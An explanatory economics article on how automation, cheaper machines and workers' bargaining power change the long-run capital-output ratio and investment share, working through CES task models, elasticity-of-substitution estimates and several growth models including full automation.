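# How automation and workers' bargaining power affect the capital-output ratio and the investment share

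## What fixes the capital-output ratio and the investment share in the long run?

The capital-output ratio (K/Y) is the value of an economy's capital (K), meaning its machines, buildings and software, divided by the value of its annual output (Y). An economy with a K/Y of 1.5 has capital worth eighteen months of output. The investment share (I/Y) is the fraction of annual output that goes into new capital. Gross investment includes the replacement of worn-out equipment, which net investment excludes.

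Automation, the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, should raise both ratios, and in most long-run models it does. Results vary much more for workers' bargaining power, meaning their ability to win pay above what they would get without a deal. Weaker bargaining power lowers both ratios in some models, leaves them unchanged in others, and raises them in a third group. These models share most of their structure, so we can trace the different results to particular assumptions.

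Every dollar spent on output is income for someone. The labour share is the part of this income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of firms, partly as payment for the use of their capital and partly, in many models, as profit above all costs.

The long run here means a steady state, or balanced growth path, in which output and capital grow at constant rates while K/Y, I/Y and the income shares stay constant. No real economy is in a steady state, but the concept is useful for comparing K/Y before a permanent change in one thing with K/Y after the economy has fully adjusted to it.

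The steady state is prominent in economics largely because of Nicholas Kaldor. In a 1961 article, he proposed several "stylized facts" as a starting point for theory, including that K/Y shows no clear trend over long periods after adjusting for how intensively firms use their capital. Romer and Jones (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, describe his aim as shaping the growth models that economists were then building. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, note that the article contains no systematic data, but that economists still treat its facts as the "minimum requirement for a credible model" of growth. The facts appeal to economists partly because they are linked by arithmetic. Capital's share of income equals the return on capital multiplied by K/Y, so if any two of these are constant, the third must be too.

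Herrendorf and colleagues also explain why it is best to measure K/Y in current prices, as the text does except where marked "real". A ratio of two dollar amounts does not depend on a base year, and it reflects the prices people face when they decide what to buy. But price changes alone can move the ratio. K/Y in the United Kingdom has risen since 1990, mainly because houses became more expensive.

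### From capital to investment

Next year's capital is this year's capital, minus what wears out, plus new investment. If δ is the depreciation rate, the fraction of capital that wears out each year, then

K(next year) = (1 − δ) · K + I

In a steady state capital grows at a constant rate g, so next year's capital is also (1 + g) · K. Setting the two equal gives I = (g + δ) · K, and dividing by output gives the link between the two ratios:

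I/Y = (g + δ) × K/Y

If K/Y is 1.5, growth is 2% a year and depreciation is 7%, the investment share is (2% + 7%) × 1.5, or 13.5% of output. Of that, 10.5 points replace depreciated capital and 3 points add to the capital stock. If K/Y is 10% higher, at 1.65, the investment share is also 10% higher, at 14.85%. So a theory that predicts a change in K/Y also predicts the same percentage change in the investment share, as long as growth and depreciation don't change.

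The depreciation rate may change over time because it depends on what kind of capital an economy owns. In *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, Jerbashian (2024) computed annual depreciation rates for nine European countries of about 20% for computers and communications equipment, 24% for intellectual property (which includes software) and 3.6% for other capital. If an economy moved capital worth a tenth of its output from other capital into software, the capital-output ratio would not change, but the investment share would rise by about two percentage points because software needs replacing much sooner. For capital as a whole, 7% a year is a typical rate. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 6.5%, with a very wide range around it.

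The link also holds only in the steady state. While K/Y rises from 1.5 to 1.65, capital has to grow faster than output. If the rise takes ten years, the investment share is roughly 15 to 16% during that period and then falls to 14.85%. A temporary increase in investment is therefore weak evidence about the steady state that follows.

### How much capital firms want

The link ties I/Y to K/Y but does not determine K/Y itself. K/Y depends on how much capital firms choose to use, which depends on what capital costs them and what they gain from using it.

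The user cost of capital, R, is what a firm gives up each year by using a unit of capital. It consists of the return the firm's owners require, depreciation, and any loss from a fall in the asset's price. At a required return of 8% after inflation, Jerbashian's figures imply a user cost of about 11.5% a year for traditional capital such as buildings. The user cost is about 32% for computers and communications equipment, because they wear out quickly and their price fell by 4.6% a year relative to the price of output.

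What capital does for the firm depends on the technology. Suppose that making output requires a large number of tasks, and that machines perform a share a of them while workers perform the rest. This is the approach of the task models, among them Jacobo (2022), in *Back to the Surplus*. In the simplest version all machine tasks are alike and all labour tasks are alike, so a firm spreads its capital evenly and each machine task gets K/a. Adding up the tasks gives

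Y = [ a^(1/σ) · (A·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) · (B·L)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is labour, and A and B are the productivity of capital and of labour in the tasks each performs. σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative cost changes by one per cent. When σ is zero, firms use machines and workers in fixed proportions, like one driver per truck. The higher σ is, the more readily firms substitute one for the other. Because σ is the same everywhere along the curve, economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function.

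A firm keeps adding capital as long as the extra output is worth the cost. For the CES function, the extra output from one more unit of capital is

a^(1/σ) · A^((σ−1)/σ) · (Y/K)^(1/σ)

which shrinks as capital grows relative to output. In a perfectly competitive market the firm stops when this equals R. A firm with some power over its price stops sooner, because selling more means accepting a lower price. It requires each unit of capital to yield M times its cost, where M, the profit wedge, is the ratio of price to unit cost. An M of 1.1 means that about 9% of revenue is left over after the firm has paid for its labour and capital; an M of one means that nothing is left. Setting the expression above equal to M·R and solving for K/Y gives

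K/Y = a · A^(σ−1) · (M·R)^(−σ)

This condition is the demand for capital, and nearly every model in the field contains some version of it. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, derive the same condition but scale the weight on capital differently. Here, a equals their weight raised to the power σ, so with σ at 0.5, a 10% rise in their weight raises a by only about 5%.

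The formula is simplest when σ equals one, the Cobb-Douglas case that most textbooks use. Capital's productivity drops out and

K/Y = a / (M·R)

Suppose the required return is 8% and depreciation is 7%, so R is 15%, and M is 1.1. A task weight a of 0.2475 then gives the K/Y of 1.5 from the earlier example. Owners receive 22.5% of output for the use of their capital (0.15 × 1.5) and another 9.1% as profit, so the labour share is 68.4%. If the task weight a rises by 10% and nothing else changes, K/Y rises to 1.65 and the investment share to 14.85%.

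### What automation and bargaining power change

Automation enters as a rise in a, which can have the opposite effect from a rise in A. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes technology that makes capital more productive from technology that lets capital take over tasks previously done by workers. A faster loom in a mill that already weaves by machine raises A, while the first power loom in a mill of hand weavers raises a. More machine tasks mean more capital per unit of output whatever the value of σ. Better machines can raise or lower K/Y, depending on σ. If σ is below one, K/Y falls because the firm needs less capital to do the machine tasks and does not shift enough work to machines to make up for it. Cheaper machines have the same effect as better ones, because the formula defines a unit of capital as an amount worth one unit of output. When the price of machines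 falls, that amount buys more machinery, which counts as a higher A.

The labour share equals 1/M − R·K/Y, the share of income left after profit and the cost of capital. If M and R are unchanged, the labour share must fall when a rises. This agrees with *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which finds that automation always reduces labour's share of value added.

Automation cannot keep raising a in a steady state, because K/Y would keep rising too. Either automation stops or new tasks for workers appear fast enough to offset it, as they do on Jacobo's balanced growth path. Unless σ is exactly one, A must also be constant for K/Y to stay constant, so long-run growth has to come from B, the productivity of labour. A model's prediction that automation raises K/Y is therefore a comparison between one steady state and another with a permanently higher a.

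Workers' bargaining power changes K/Y only if it changes something in the formula for K/Y, which includes neither the wage nor employment. Higher wages do give firms a reason to use more capital per worker. But if R and M stay the same, firms also hire fewer people and produce less, and in the new steady state capital and output have fallen in the same proportion.

Workers' bargaining power could affect K/Y through M. If workers and owners bargain over a surplus, weaker workers leave more of it to the owners, the wedge between price and cost widens, and K/Y falls. Jacobo's model works roughly like this. It counts depreciation but no required return as a cost of capital, so all other income of owners is surplus, and greater institutional support for workers raises both K/Y and I/Y. Bargaining power could also act through R. If workers can capture part of the return on a machine after the firm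 has paid for it (known as hold-up), investors behave as if capital cost more than it does. Weaker bargaining power then lowers the effective user cost and raises K/Y. Finally, bargaining power may affect neither M nor R. In Bergholt and colleagues' model, a union pushes wages above what workers would accept in a competitive market. This wage markup affects employment and output but has no long-run effect on the labour share or K/Y.

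That last result depends on what holds R in place. The households in Bergholt and colleagues' model are willing to own any amount of capital as long as it pays a return equal to their rate of impatience, which the calibration puts at about 1% a quarter. If the return is higher, they save more, and the extra capital pushes it back down. Capital supply is therefore perfectly elastic, so R always returns to the same value and any change in a or M has its full effect on K/Y. If households will hold more wealth only at a higher return, R rises when firms want more capital, which offsets part of the increase in K/Y. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that automation raises the return to wealth. Economists who agree on the formula and the size of an automation shock can therefore still disagree about K/Y if they make different assumptions about how households save.

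### How large is the elasticity of substitution?

In the formula, σ is the exponent on M·R, so it determines how strongly K/Y responds to changes in the profit wedge M or the user cost R. The four economies in the table start from the same point (K/Y of 1.5, investment share of 13.5%, labour share of 68.4%). In each, a higher required return raises R by 10%, from 15% to 16.5%. The last column instead shows the effect of raising A by 10% with R unchanged.

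| σ | K/Y after R rises 10% | I/Y after R rises 10% | Labour share after R rises 10% | K/Y after A rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 13.1% | 66.9% | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 12.9% | 67.3% | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 12.3% | 68.4% | 1.50 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 12.0% | 68.9% | 1.54 |

Whether the labour share in the fourth column and K/Y in the fifth rise or fall depends on whether σ is above or below one. A low σ also weakens the effect of bargaining power on K/Y relative to that of automation, at least where bargaining power works through M. With R fixed, raising a by 10% raises K/Y by 10% at any σ, whereas raising M by 10% lowers K/Y by 9% if σ is one and by less than 5% if σ is 0.5.

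Most surveys put σ below one. The standard reference is Chirinko (2008), who took the logarithm of the capital-demand formula, which makes σ the slope of a line relating K/Y to the user cost. The studies he reviewed estimated σ at anywhere from zero to 3.4, and he judged that the weight of the evidence favours 0.40 to 0.60. σ is hard to measure mainly because it describes what firms do after they have fully adjusted, while the data record firms that are still adjusting. When Chirinko and two co-authors applied three long-run methods to a single set of US firms, they got 0.52, 0.54 and 0.40, a much narrower spread than in the wider literature.

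Later estimates of the elasticity are mostly in this range too. Chirinko and Mallick (2017) filtered short-lived movements out of their data and estimated 0.40. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) used plant-level data to estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole, counting both substitution within plants and shifts of production between them. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run value for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87.

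The lowest well-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor comes from *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), which collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their plain average is 0.9, close to the value of one that Cobb-Douglas assumes. But less precise estimates tend to be larger, as one would expect if researchers keep trying specifications until a noisy estimate is large enough to be statistically significant, and then publish that one. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and that use information on firms' demand for capital, lowers it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

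I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 possible that 0.3 is too low. Chirinko and Mallick found that methods which leave short-run movements in the data give estimates 40 to 70% below their benchmark, and a correction for selective publication does nothing about that. A σ somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 fits most of this evidence.

Some prominent economists have argued that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* lists 1.25 from Karabarbounis and Neiman, who compared trends in the price of capital across countries, and 1.3 to 1.6 from Piketty, compared with 0.84 from a study of the whole US economy. Estimates above one are in the minority, and Gechert and colleagues found that cross-country comparisons push estimates up.

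A better reason to be wary of a single σ is that there are different kinds of capital. *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* (Jerbashian, 2026) finds that in Europe computers and intellectual property together substitute readily for labour, with an elasticity above one, while traditional capital complements it. The implied σ for all capital is below one but rising, whereas in the 2024 draft it was above one. Such a change between two versions of a careful paper suggests that the aggregate figure depends heavily on modelling choices. A σ of 0.5 is also least likely to be right for the capital most closely connected with automation.

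## How much does automation raise the capital-output ratio?

Automation raises the task weight a in the formula K/Y = a · A^(σ−1) · (M·R)^(−σ). If the other terms stay the same, K/Y rises by the same percentage as a. Most disagreement about the size of the effect concerns R, which rises if households require a higher return to own the extra machines. In a few models, saving falls so far that the capital stock shrinks.

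### From one automated task to more capital

Suppose an insurance company pays a clerk $60,000 a year to check claims, and $150,000 worth of computers and software can now do the same work. At a user cost of 32% a year, about what Jerbashian's figures imply for computers, the system costs $48,000 a year. The company replaces the clerk, and the economy uses $150,000 more capital to check the same number of claims. If the clerk had cost only $45,000 a year, the company would have kept the clerk and the capital stock would not have changed.

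The same comparison applies to any task. If a worker costs w a year and completes B units of the task, each unit costs w/B. A unit of capital costs R a year and completes A units, so each of those costs R/A. The firm automates the task only if

R/A < w/B

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) puts this kind of choice in a model of long-run growth, and Moll and colleagues use its description of production. The condition matters because *a* counts the tasks machines perform, which may be fewer than those they could perform. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how this can happen across a whole economy. If machines become able to do many tasks while capital is still scarce, the cost of using capital rises until it equals the cost of labour. Firms then leave some automatable tasks to workers, and further technical advances change nothing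 until households have accumulated more capital.

Once a firm has switched, the formula gives the amount of capital it uses. Each machine task needs A^(σ−1) · (M·R)^(−σ) units of capital per unit of output, which is K/Y divided by a. This amount does not depend on how many other tasks machines perform, so K/Y rises in proportion to a when R stays the same.

The wage does not affect this amount either. Replacing a clerk who costs $49,000 adds as much capital as replacing one who costs $60,000. Replacing the more expensive clerk saves more and so makes the economy more productive, but this raises capital and output in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. A large rise in K/Y therefore does not mean that automation has been especially useful.

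Automation lowers K/Y before raising it. Korinek and Suh prove that with a fixed capital stock, automation raises both output and the return on capital as long as labour is the scarcer input. K/Y falls at first because the same capital produces more output. The higher return then leads households to save more, and capital grows faster than output until K/Y exceeds its original level.

How much K/Y rises depends on when households stop accumulating capital. In the standard model, one representative household makes all the saving decisions. Its consumption grows at the rate (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the return on capital after depreciation, ρ is the household's rate of impatience, and γ measures how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. In an economy without long-run growth, consumption is eventually constant, which requires r to equal ρ. R therefore returns to its original level, and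 K/Y rises in proportion to a.

A steady state also requires firms to create new tasks for workers as fast as they automate old ones. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this happens because automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to invent new tasks.

### When households want a higher return

It is extreme to assume that a household will own any amount of capital at an unchanged return. Moll and colleagues instead model many households, a fraction p of which lose all their wealth each year and are left with only their wages. This loss can represent an owner dying without caring about heirs, an heir spending everything, or a business becoming worthless.

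The return then follows from a simple piece of accounting. Households that keep their fortunes add to their wealth at the rate (r − ρ)/γ. They do this in proportion to their total resources, which are their capital plus the present value of their future wages. If W is the economy's yearly wage bill, these resources are K + W/r. Total capital is constant when new saving equals the wealth that disappears:

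((r − ρ)/γ) · (K + W/r) = p · K

Solving for the return gives

r = ρ + p·γ · rK/(rK + W)

The fraction at the end is the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after depreciation. Everyone in this economy starts with only their wages, so all capital was originally saved from wages. The larger capital's share of income is, the faster households have to accumulate capital, and they will only do so if the return is higher. When p is zero, the last term is zero and r equals ρ, as in the standard model. The result holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, not just the Cobb-Douglas form that Moll and colleagues use for most of their analysis.

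In this numerical example, σ and M equal one, so a is also capital's share of income before depreciation. The discount rate ρ is 3%, p·γ is 0.08, depreciation is 5%, and there is no long-run growth. Automation raises a from 0.35 to 0.40. The middle column shows an economy that starts from the same point but whose households hold the return fixed.

| | Before automation | After, return fixed | After, return rises |
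|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital (r) | 4.65% | 4.65% | 5.00% |
| User cost (R) | 9.65% | 9.65% | 10.00% |
| Net capital share | 20.6% | 24.3% | 25.0% |
| K/Y | 3.63 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Gross I/Y | 18.1% | 20.7% | 20.0% |

With a fixed return, K/Y rises by 14%, the same percentage as a. When the return can rise, K/Y rises by 10%. The return increases by about a third of a percentage point, which removes more than a quarter of the effect.

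The size of this offset depends on depreciation and σ. Depreciation is part of the user cost R but does not change with automation, so the larger its share of R, the less a change in r matters. If capital never wore out, a small percentage rise in a would raise K/Y by only ρ/r times that percentage. A lower σ also makes the offset smaller, because firms that cannot easily substitute labour for machines keep using them when they become more expensive. With σ at 0.5, the same 14% rise in a lifts K/Y by 12%, even though the return rises slightly more, to 5.06%.

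Moll and colleagues apply the model to the United States between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share of income in their data rose from 34.5% to about 43%. They start from a capital-output ratio of 3, a return of 6.5% and depreciation of 5%, which gives a user cost of 11.5%. With p at 4.5% a year and γ at 2, a return one percentage point higher would lead households to hold roughly 50% more wealth in the long run.

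If the return were fixed, the higher capital share would require K/Y to rise by 25%. In their model, K/Y and the ratio of investment to output both rise by 15%. The 15% figure treats the increase in the user cost as a full percentage point. In their simulation of the simple model, the return rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, and the same arithmetic then gives about 17%.

The exercise also shows that automation can lower average wages when a higher return is needed to draw in more capital. Moll and colleagues assume that machines do the newly automated tasks 30% more cheaply than workers did, which raises the economy's productivity by 2.5%. If the return to capital were fixed, workers would eventually receive all of that gain. In their model the return rises, so the gain goes to owners of capital instead, and average wages end up about 1% lower.

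The 15% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. It relies on Moll and colleagues' benchmark assumption that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, though they recognise that markups and other forces also contributed. They also assume a fairly elastic supply of capital, but say that much of the evidence points to a less elastic one. In that case, the return would rise more and K/Y would rise less.

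Evidence on returns gives the mechanism some support. Moll and colleagues argue that the relevant return is the one on business owners' wealth, which they calculate has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s. They first estimate the return on productive capital by dividing capital income after depreciation and taxes by the capital's replacement cost and adding expected capital gains. Their three measures of this return rose by one to two points between 1970 and 2020. They then adjust for the borrowing of rich investors, who own about $1.30 of business capital for each dollar of net worth. The return on safe assets fell by about three points between 1960 and 2020, which seems to contradict the mechanism, but they argue that this is not the relevant return.

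The return on capital is more useful for estimating K/Y than the return to wealth, because part of the rise in the return to wealth comes from cheaper borrowing. In the calibration above, automation raises K/Y by 15% if the return on capital rises by one percentage point, and by only 6% if it rises by two. The return would have to rise by 2.8 points to cancel the effect of automation.

The weakness of this evidence is that the measured return counts everything owners receive beyond depreciation and taxes. If firms gained more power over prices, the profit wedge M would rise, and the extra profits would raise the measured return on capital even if R had not changed. We would therefore expect measured returns to rise with automation when the supply of capital is limited, but also with higher markups and no automation.

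### Can automation reduce capital?

In the model of Moll and colleagues, a higher return slows the rise in K/Y but never reverses it. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, reach a different result because they make different assumptions about who saves. People in their model live for two periods. The young are unskilled, earn a wage and save half of it. They invest these savings in machines and in their own skills, and live on the income from both when they are old.

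In the model, machines and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes, and machines become ten times as productive. The generation that is old at the time gains a lot because it owns the machines. The next generation earns only half as much when young and so saves half as much, which leaves its successors with fewer machines and fewer skills. After a few generations the economy stabilizes. By then the unskilled wage has fallen from 5.10 to 2.03 and the stock of machines from 1.13 to 0.57, while output has risen from 18.11 to 22.66.

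K/Y therefore falls too, by about 60%, from 0.062 to 0.025 of one period's output. Both figures are small because a period is half a lifetime. Since machines last exactly one period, the share of output invested in them falls by the same percentage.

The fall follows almost directly from the saving rule, under which total wealth, including skills, always equals half the wages of the young. Those wages fall from 28% of output to 9%, so wealth falls from 14% of output to 4.5%. The return on saving quadruples, but this doesn't change how much people save. With the preferences that Sachs and Kotlikoff assume, a higher return makes saving more attractive but also less necessary, and the two effects cancel exactly.

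Capital's share of income rises from 32% to 51% even though K/Y falls by 60%. The share equals the return on capital multiplied by K/Y, and the return quadruples. Someone who saw only the income shares would wrongly conclude that this economy had become much more capital-intensive.

This result is more credible if most saving comes from young workers' wages. The old in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model consume everything they have, but in the economy of Moll and colleagues, owners reinvest part of their capital income, so a higher return adds to the supply of capital. In rich countries, people who keep accumulating wealth until late in life own a large part of it, which makes such a large fall in K/Y unlikely. Sachs and Kotlikoff also show that policy can reverse the fall in the capital stock. If the government takes some of the machines from the generation that gains and pays the income from them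 to the young, the stock of machines ends up at 2.15, well above where it started.

Saving also matters in the similar models of *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), where better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions, small improvements in robots do harm in the long run while large ones help.

Capital also shrinks in a model that combines automation with faster depreciation. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) studies households that move between low and high skill and save partly because they cannot insure against losing a good wage. Automation makes the economy more productive but displaces low-skilled work, changes workers' chances of becoming skilled, and makes existing capital obsolete. In the pessimistic scenario, depreciation rises from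 6% a year to about 19%.

In this scenario the capital stock falls by 20% but output falls by 22%, so K/Y rises by about 3%. The table compares the economy without automation with three versions of the automated economy, which differ only in how automation affects workers' chances of moving between skill levels. The ratios follow from Bayraktar's figures for capital, output and depreciation.

| | K | Output | K/Y | Return on capital | Gross I/Y |
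|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 2.54 | 1.40 | 1.82 | 13.8% | 11% |
| Workers lose skills | 2.04 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 0.1% | 36% |
| No effect on skills | 2.69 | 1.50 | 1.79 | 1.0% | 34% |
| Workers gain skills | 2.90 | 1.82 | 1.59 | 3.5% | 30% |

When workers gain skills, the economy has more capital than without automation, but its capital-output ratio (K/Y) is 12% lower. When they lose skills, it has less capital and a slightly higher K/Y. The likely reason is precautionary saving. Workers who face a worse future hold more wealth relative to their income, even at almost no return, while those with better prospects have less need to save.

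K/Y changes so little in the pessimistic scenario because capital's weight in production (a) stays at 0.36 and the user cost of capital (R) barely changes. Automation in this model changes productivity, the supply of labour, depreciation and the willingness to save, but not capital's weight, so it can affect K/Y only through R. Higher depreciation adds 13 percentage points to R, and the lower return subtracts almost 14.

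The investment share, by contrast, more than triples, because depreciation has tripled and the economy has to replace its machines much sooner.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Bayraktar describes the pessimistic scenario as a stress test and has no direct estimate of how much automation speeds up obsolescence. In a more optimistic scenario, with larger productivity gains and little extra obsolescence, capital rises by 63% and output by 44%, which raises K/Y by 13%. Neither scenario is a forecast, but together they show that a fall in the capital stock is poor evidence of a fall in K/Y.

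### Cheaper machines

Automation raises a, while a fall in the price of machines acts like a rise in A. The two are easy to confuse because computers have become both much cheaper and more widely used. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) attributed much of the worldwide decline in the labour share to cheaper investment goods, an explanation that requires σ to be above one.

If the price of machines relative to output falls by 2% a year for 40 years, it ends at 45% of its initial level. From the old steady state to the new one, with R and M unchanged, the value of capital relative to output is multiplied by 0.45^(1−σ). The quantity of machinery relative to output, which "real" K/Y measures, is multiplied by 0.45^(−σ).

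| σ | Real K/Y | K/Y in current prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +62% | −28% |
| 1 | +124% | 0% |
| 1.25 | +175% | +22% |

If σ is 0.6, which is within the range most evidence supports, firms buy 62% more machinery per unit of output. This does not fully offset the lower price, so the value of the capital stock falls by 28% relative to output. Capital's share of income also falls by 28%, and the labour share rises. Cheaper machines can reduce the labour share only if σ is above one, and Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that it is 1.25.

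Comparing real and current-price K/Y can distinguish automation from cheaper machines. Automation with no change in the price of machines raises both ratios by the same percentage. Cheaper machines raise real K/Y by much more than current-price K/Y, and if σ is below one, they lower current-price K/Y. A sharp rise in real K/Y is therefore weak evidence of automation unless current-price K/Y also rises.

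While machine prices are falling by 2% a year, owners need compensation for the loss in value, which raises the user cost, R, by about two percentage points. With σ at 0.6, an increase in R from 15% to 17% lowers K/Y by a further 7%. This part of the effect disappears when prices stop falling.

The two developments are hard to separate completely, because a lower price also makes more tasks worth automating. When the price of the claims-checking system drops from $150,000 to $100,000, companies that already use it need less money for it. Companies whose clerks cost $45,000 a year had no reason to buy it before, but now they replace the clerks with it, which raises a. Cheaper machines may therefore raise K/Y overall even if σ is well below one, provided that enough tasks were close to being worth automating.

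### Automation and better machines together

With σ below one, neither a nor A can keep rising alone in a steady state. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu, 2022) shows that both can rise together without changing the ratios.

Their model has two kinds of technical progress, both of which take place in machines. Innovators automate new tasks, which raises the share of tasks that machines perform, and they improve the machines in tasks that are already automated. Because σ is below one, a task in which machines improve becomes cheap and takes up a smaller part of the economy's spending. Capital's share of income is

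β/Z

where β is the share of automated tasks and Z is an index of how productive the machines in them are. In the notation of the general formula, β is a, and 1/Z corresponds to A^(σ−1). Automation pushes the capital share up and better machines push it down. If β and Z grow at the same rate, it stays constant.

Suppose machines perform half of all tasks and capital receives 35% of income, so Z is 1.43. If machines come to perform 60% of tasks, Z must rise to 1.71 to keep capital's share at 35%. With σ at 0.5, machines must become 44% more productive to produce this 20% rise in Z. If their productivity rises by less, capital's share will end up above 35%.

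Capital in the model lasts only one use, so all capital income goes into replacing it and the investment share equals the capital share. The model is therefore unsuitable for predicting the level of K/Y, but the offsetting forces would work the same way with durable machines. If a · A^(σ−1), R, and M are constant, so is K/Y.

Growth comes from the tasks that have not yet been automated. As these tasks become fewer, the same workers can do more of each. If innovators automate 1% of the remaining labour tasks every year and σ is 0.5, output per person grows by 2% a year. The share of automated tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it.

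Jones and Liu use US data on labour productivity and the labour share to infer automation (β) and the index of machine productivity (Z) for each year from 1947 to 2019. The two moved roughly in parallel from the late 1940s to the early 1990s. Between 2000 and 2010, automation surged while the index fell, and after 2010 they again moved in parallel, but more slowly. The index can fall even if no machine gets worse, because newly automated tasks may use machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers, which lowers the average.

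This is a possible history of US technology, but the exercise does not test it, because with two unknown series and two observed ones, some combination of β and Z will fit almost any data. A test needs a third series, such as investment. In this model, the investment share should have risen by as much as the labour share fell during the 2000s.

A long-run forecast that automation will raise K/Y by 10 or 15% assumes that existing machines do not improve faster than usual at the same time. If a new technology such as computing both automates more tasks and makes machines better at the tasks they already do, K/Y may hardly change even though machines have taken over a large part of the economy's work.

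### What happens when machines can do everything?

The discussion so far has assumed that some tasks always remain with workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, however, firms eventually automate all tasks if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, and the forces that would otherwise restore balance never operate.

Korinek and Suh examine what follows. Their paper concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every task that people can. If the most difficult human task has some finite level of complexity, machines eventually reach it, and from then on output is

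Y = A · (K + L)

Under full automation, machines and workers are interchangeable, so each additional machine adds A to output, however many there already are. The return on capital therefore no longer falls as households accumulate more of it, as it did when machines needed workers to complement them.

This removes the mechanism that brought the economy to a steady state. If A is 0.25, a dollar of capital produces 25 cents of output a year by itself. With depreciation of 7% and a discount rate of 8%, a patient household will add capital as long as the user cost it can charge exceeds 15%. Under full automation that rate is always 25%, so the household never stops accumulating capital, and neither capital nor output reaches a stationary level.

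The ratios may still stabilise. As capital grows, labour becomes negligible and K/Y approaches 1/A, which is 4 in this example. With γ at 2, consumption, capital and output all end up growing at 5% a year, and the investment share is (5% + 7%) × 4, or 48%. This is a kind of balanced growth path, but with a labour share of zero.

K/Y is also lower under full automation than just before the last tasks are automated. With σ at 0.5 and a user cost of 15%, K/Y in the general formula approaches 5.2 as a approaches one. Full automation then raises the user cost to 25% and lowers K/Y to 4. A rule that K/Y rises in proportion to a therefore fails at full automation.

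Whether capital grows without limit also depends on how households save. In the model of Moll and colleagues, fortunes disappear at rate p, and the return that households require cannot exceed ρ + p·γ. With a discount rate ρ of 3% and p·γ of 8%, the ceiling is 11%. Capital grows without limit if fully automated production returns more than this after depreciation. If it returns less, losses of wealth eventually offset new saving and the economy reaches a steady state.

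If σ is above one, the problem can arise before machines perform every task. When M is one, capital's share of income is a · (A/R)^(σ−1), and no steady state with that R exists once the share reaches 100%. With a σ of 1.25, an A of 0.25 and a user cost of 15%, this happens when machines perform 88% of tasks. If σ is below one, the share stays under 100% until machines perform every task, because the rest of production depends too heavily on the remaining labour tasks.

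All of this assumes that A stops rising. If machines continue to improve after taking over all tasks, the growth rate keeps increasing and K/Y, which is close to 1/A, keeps falling. Korinek and Suh show that growth can become explosive if machines also automate innovation, and that a fixed supply of an essential input, such as minerals, can instead stop growth.

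## Why does weaker bargaining power lower the ratio in some models?

Weaker bargaining power lowers K/Y when the income that workers lose widens the profit wedge M and nothing brings M back down. The clearest examples are two models by Juan Jacobo that combine task automation with job search and wage bargaining. Jacobo set out the first in 2022 and developed the approach further in *There is power in general equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023).

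In both models, the price of output depends on its cost:

price = (1 + μ) × unit cost

Unit cost consists of wages and depreciation, with no required return for the owners of capital. Suppose a firm spends $90 on wages and $10 on replacing worn-out machinery, and sells its output for $110. The markup μ is then 10%, and the remaining $10 has to cover interest, dividends, taxes and the cost of recruiting staff.

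In the general formula for K/Y, M then equals 1 + μ and R equals the depreciation rate δ. A standard model includes the owners' required return in R, where households' patience determines it, and only profit above that return in M. Jacobo instead includes the whole return in M, where bargaining determines it. This wedge enters the formula exactly as a markup from market power would, but it comes from the labour market.

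### How bargaining determines profit

In the 2022 model, firms pay to advertise vacancies, and unemployed workers need time to find them. Once a firm and a worker have met, both would lose something by walking away. The firm would have to recruit again and the worker would stay unemployed. Both sides therefore gain from a deal at any of a range of wages, and they bargain over which one to choose. The result is

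wage = (1 − η) · Z + η · (marginal product + H)

Z is the value of the unemployment benefits and free time a worker gives up by taking the job. The marginal product is the extra output from one more worker. H reflects hiring costs and rises with the number of vacancies per unemployed person. η is the workers' bargaining power, measured between zero and one. If η is zero, workers receive only Z.

The marginal product divided by the wage equals 1 + μ. Suppose one more worker produces $6,600 a month, Z is $5,600, H is $3,000 and η is 0.1. The wage is then $6,000 and μ is 10%. If the government cuts unemployment benefits and Z falls to $5,000, the wage falls to $5,460 and μ rises to 21%.

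Firms keep only part of this gain. A higher μ makes hiring more profitable, so they post more vacancies. Jobs become easier to find, H rises, and wages recover part of their initial fall. In the new steady state, μ is still higher than before, and wages and unemployment are lower.

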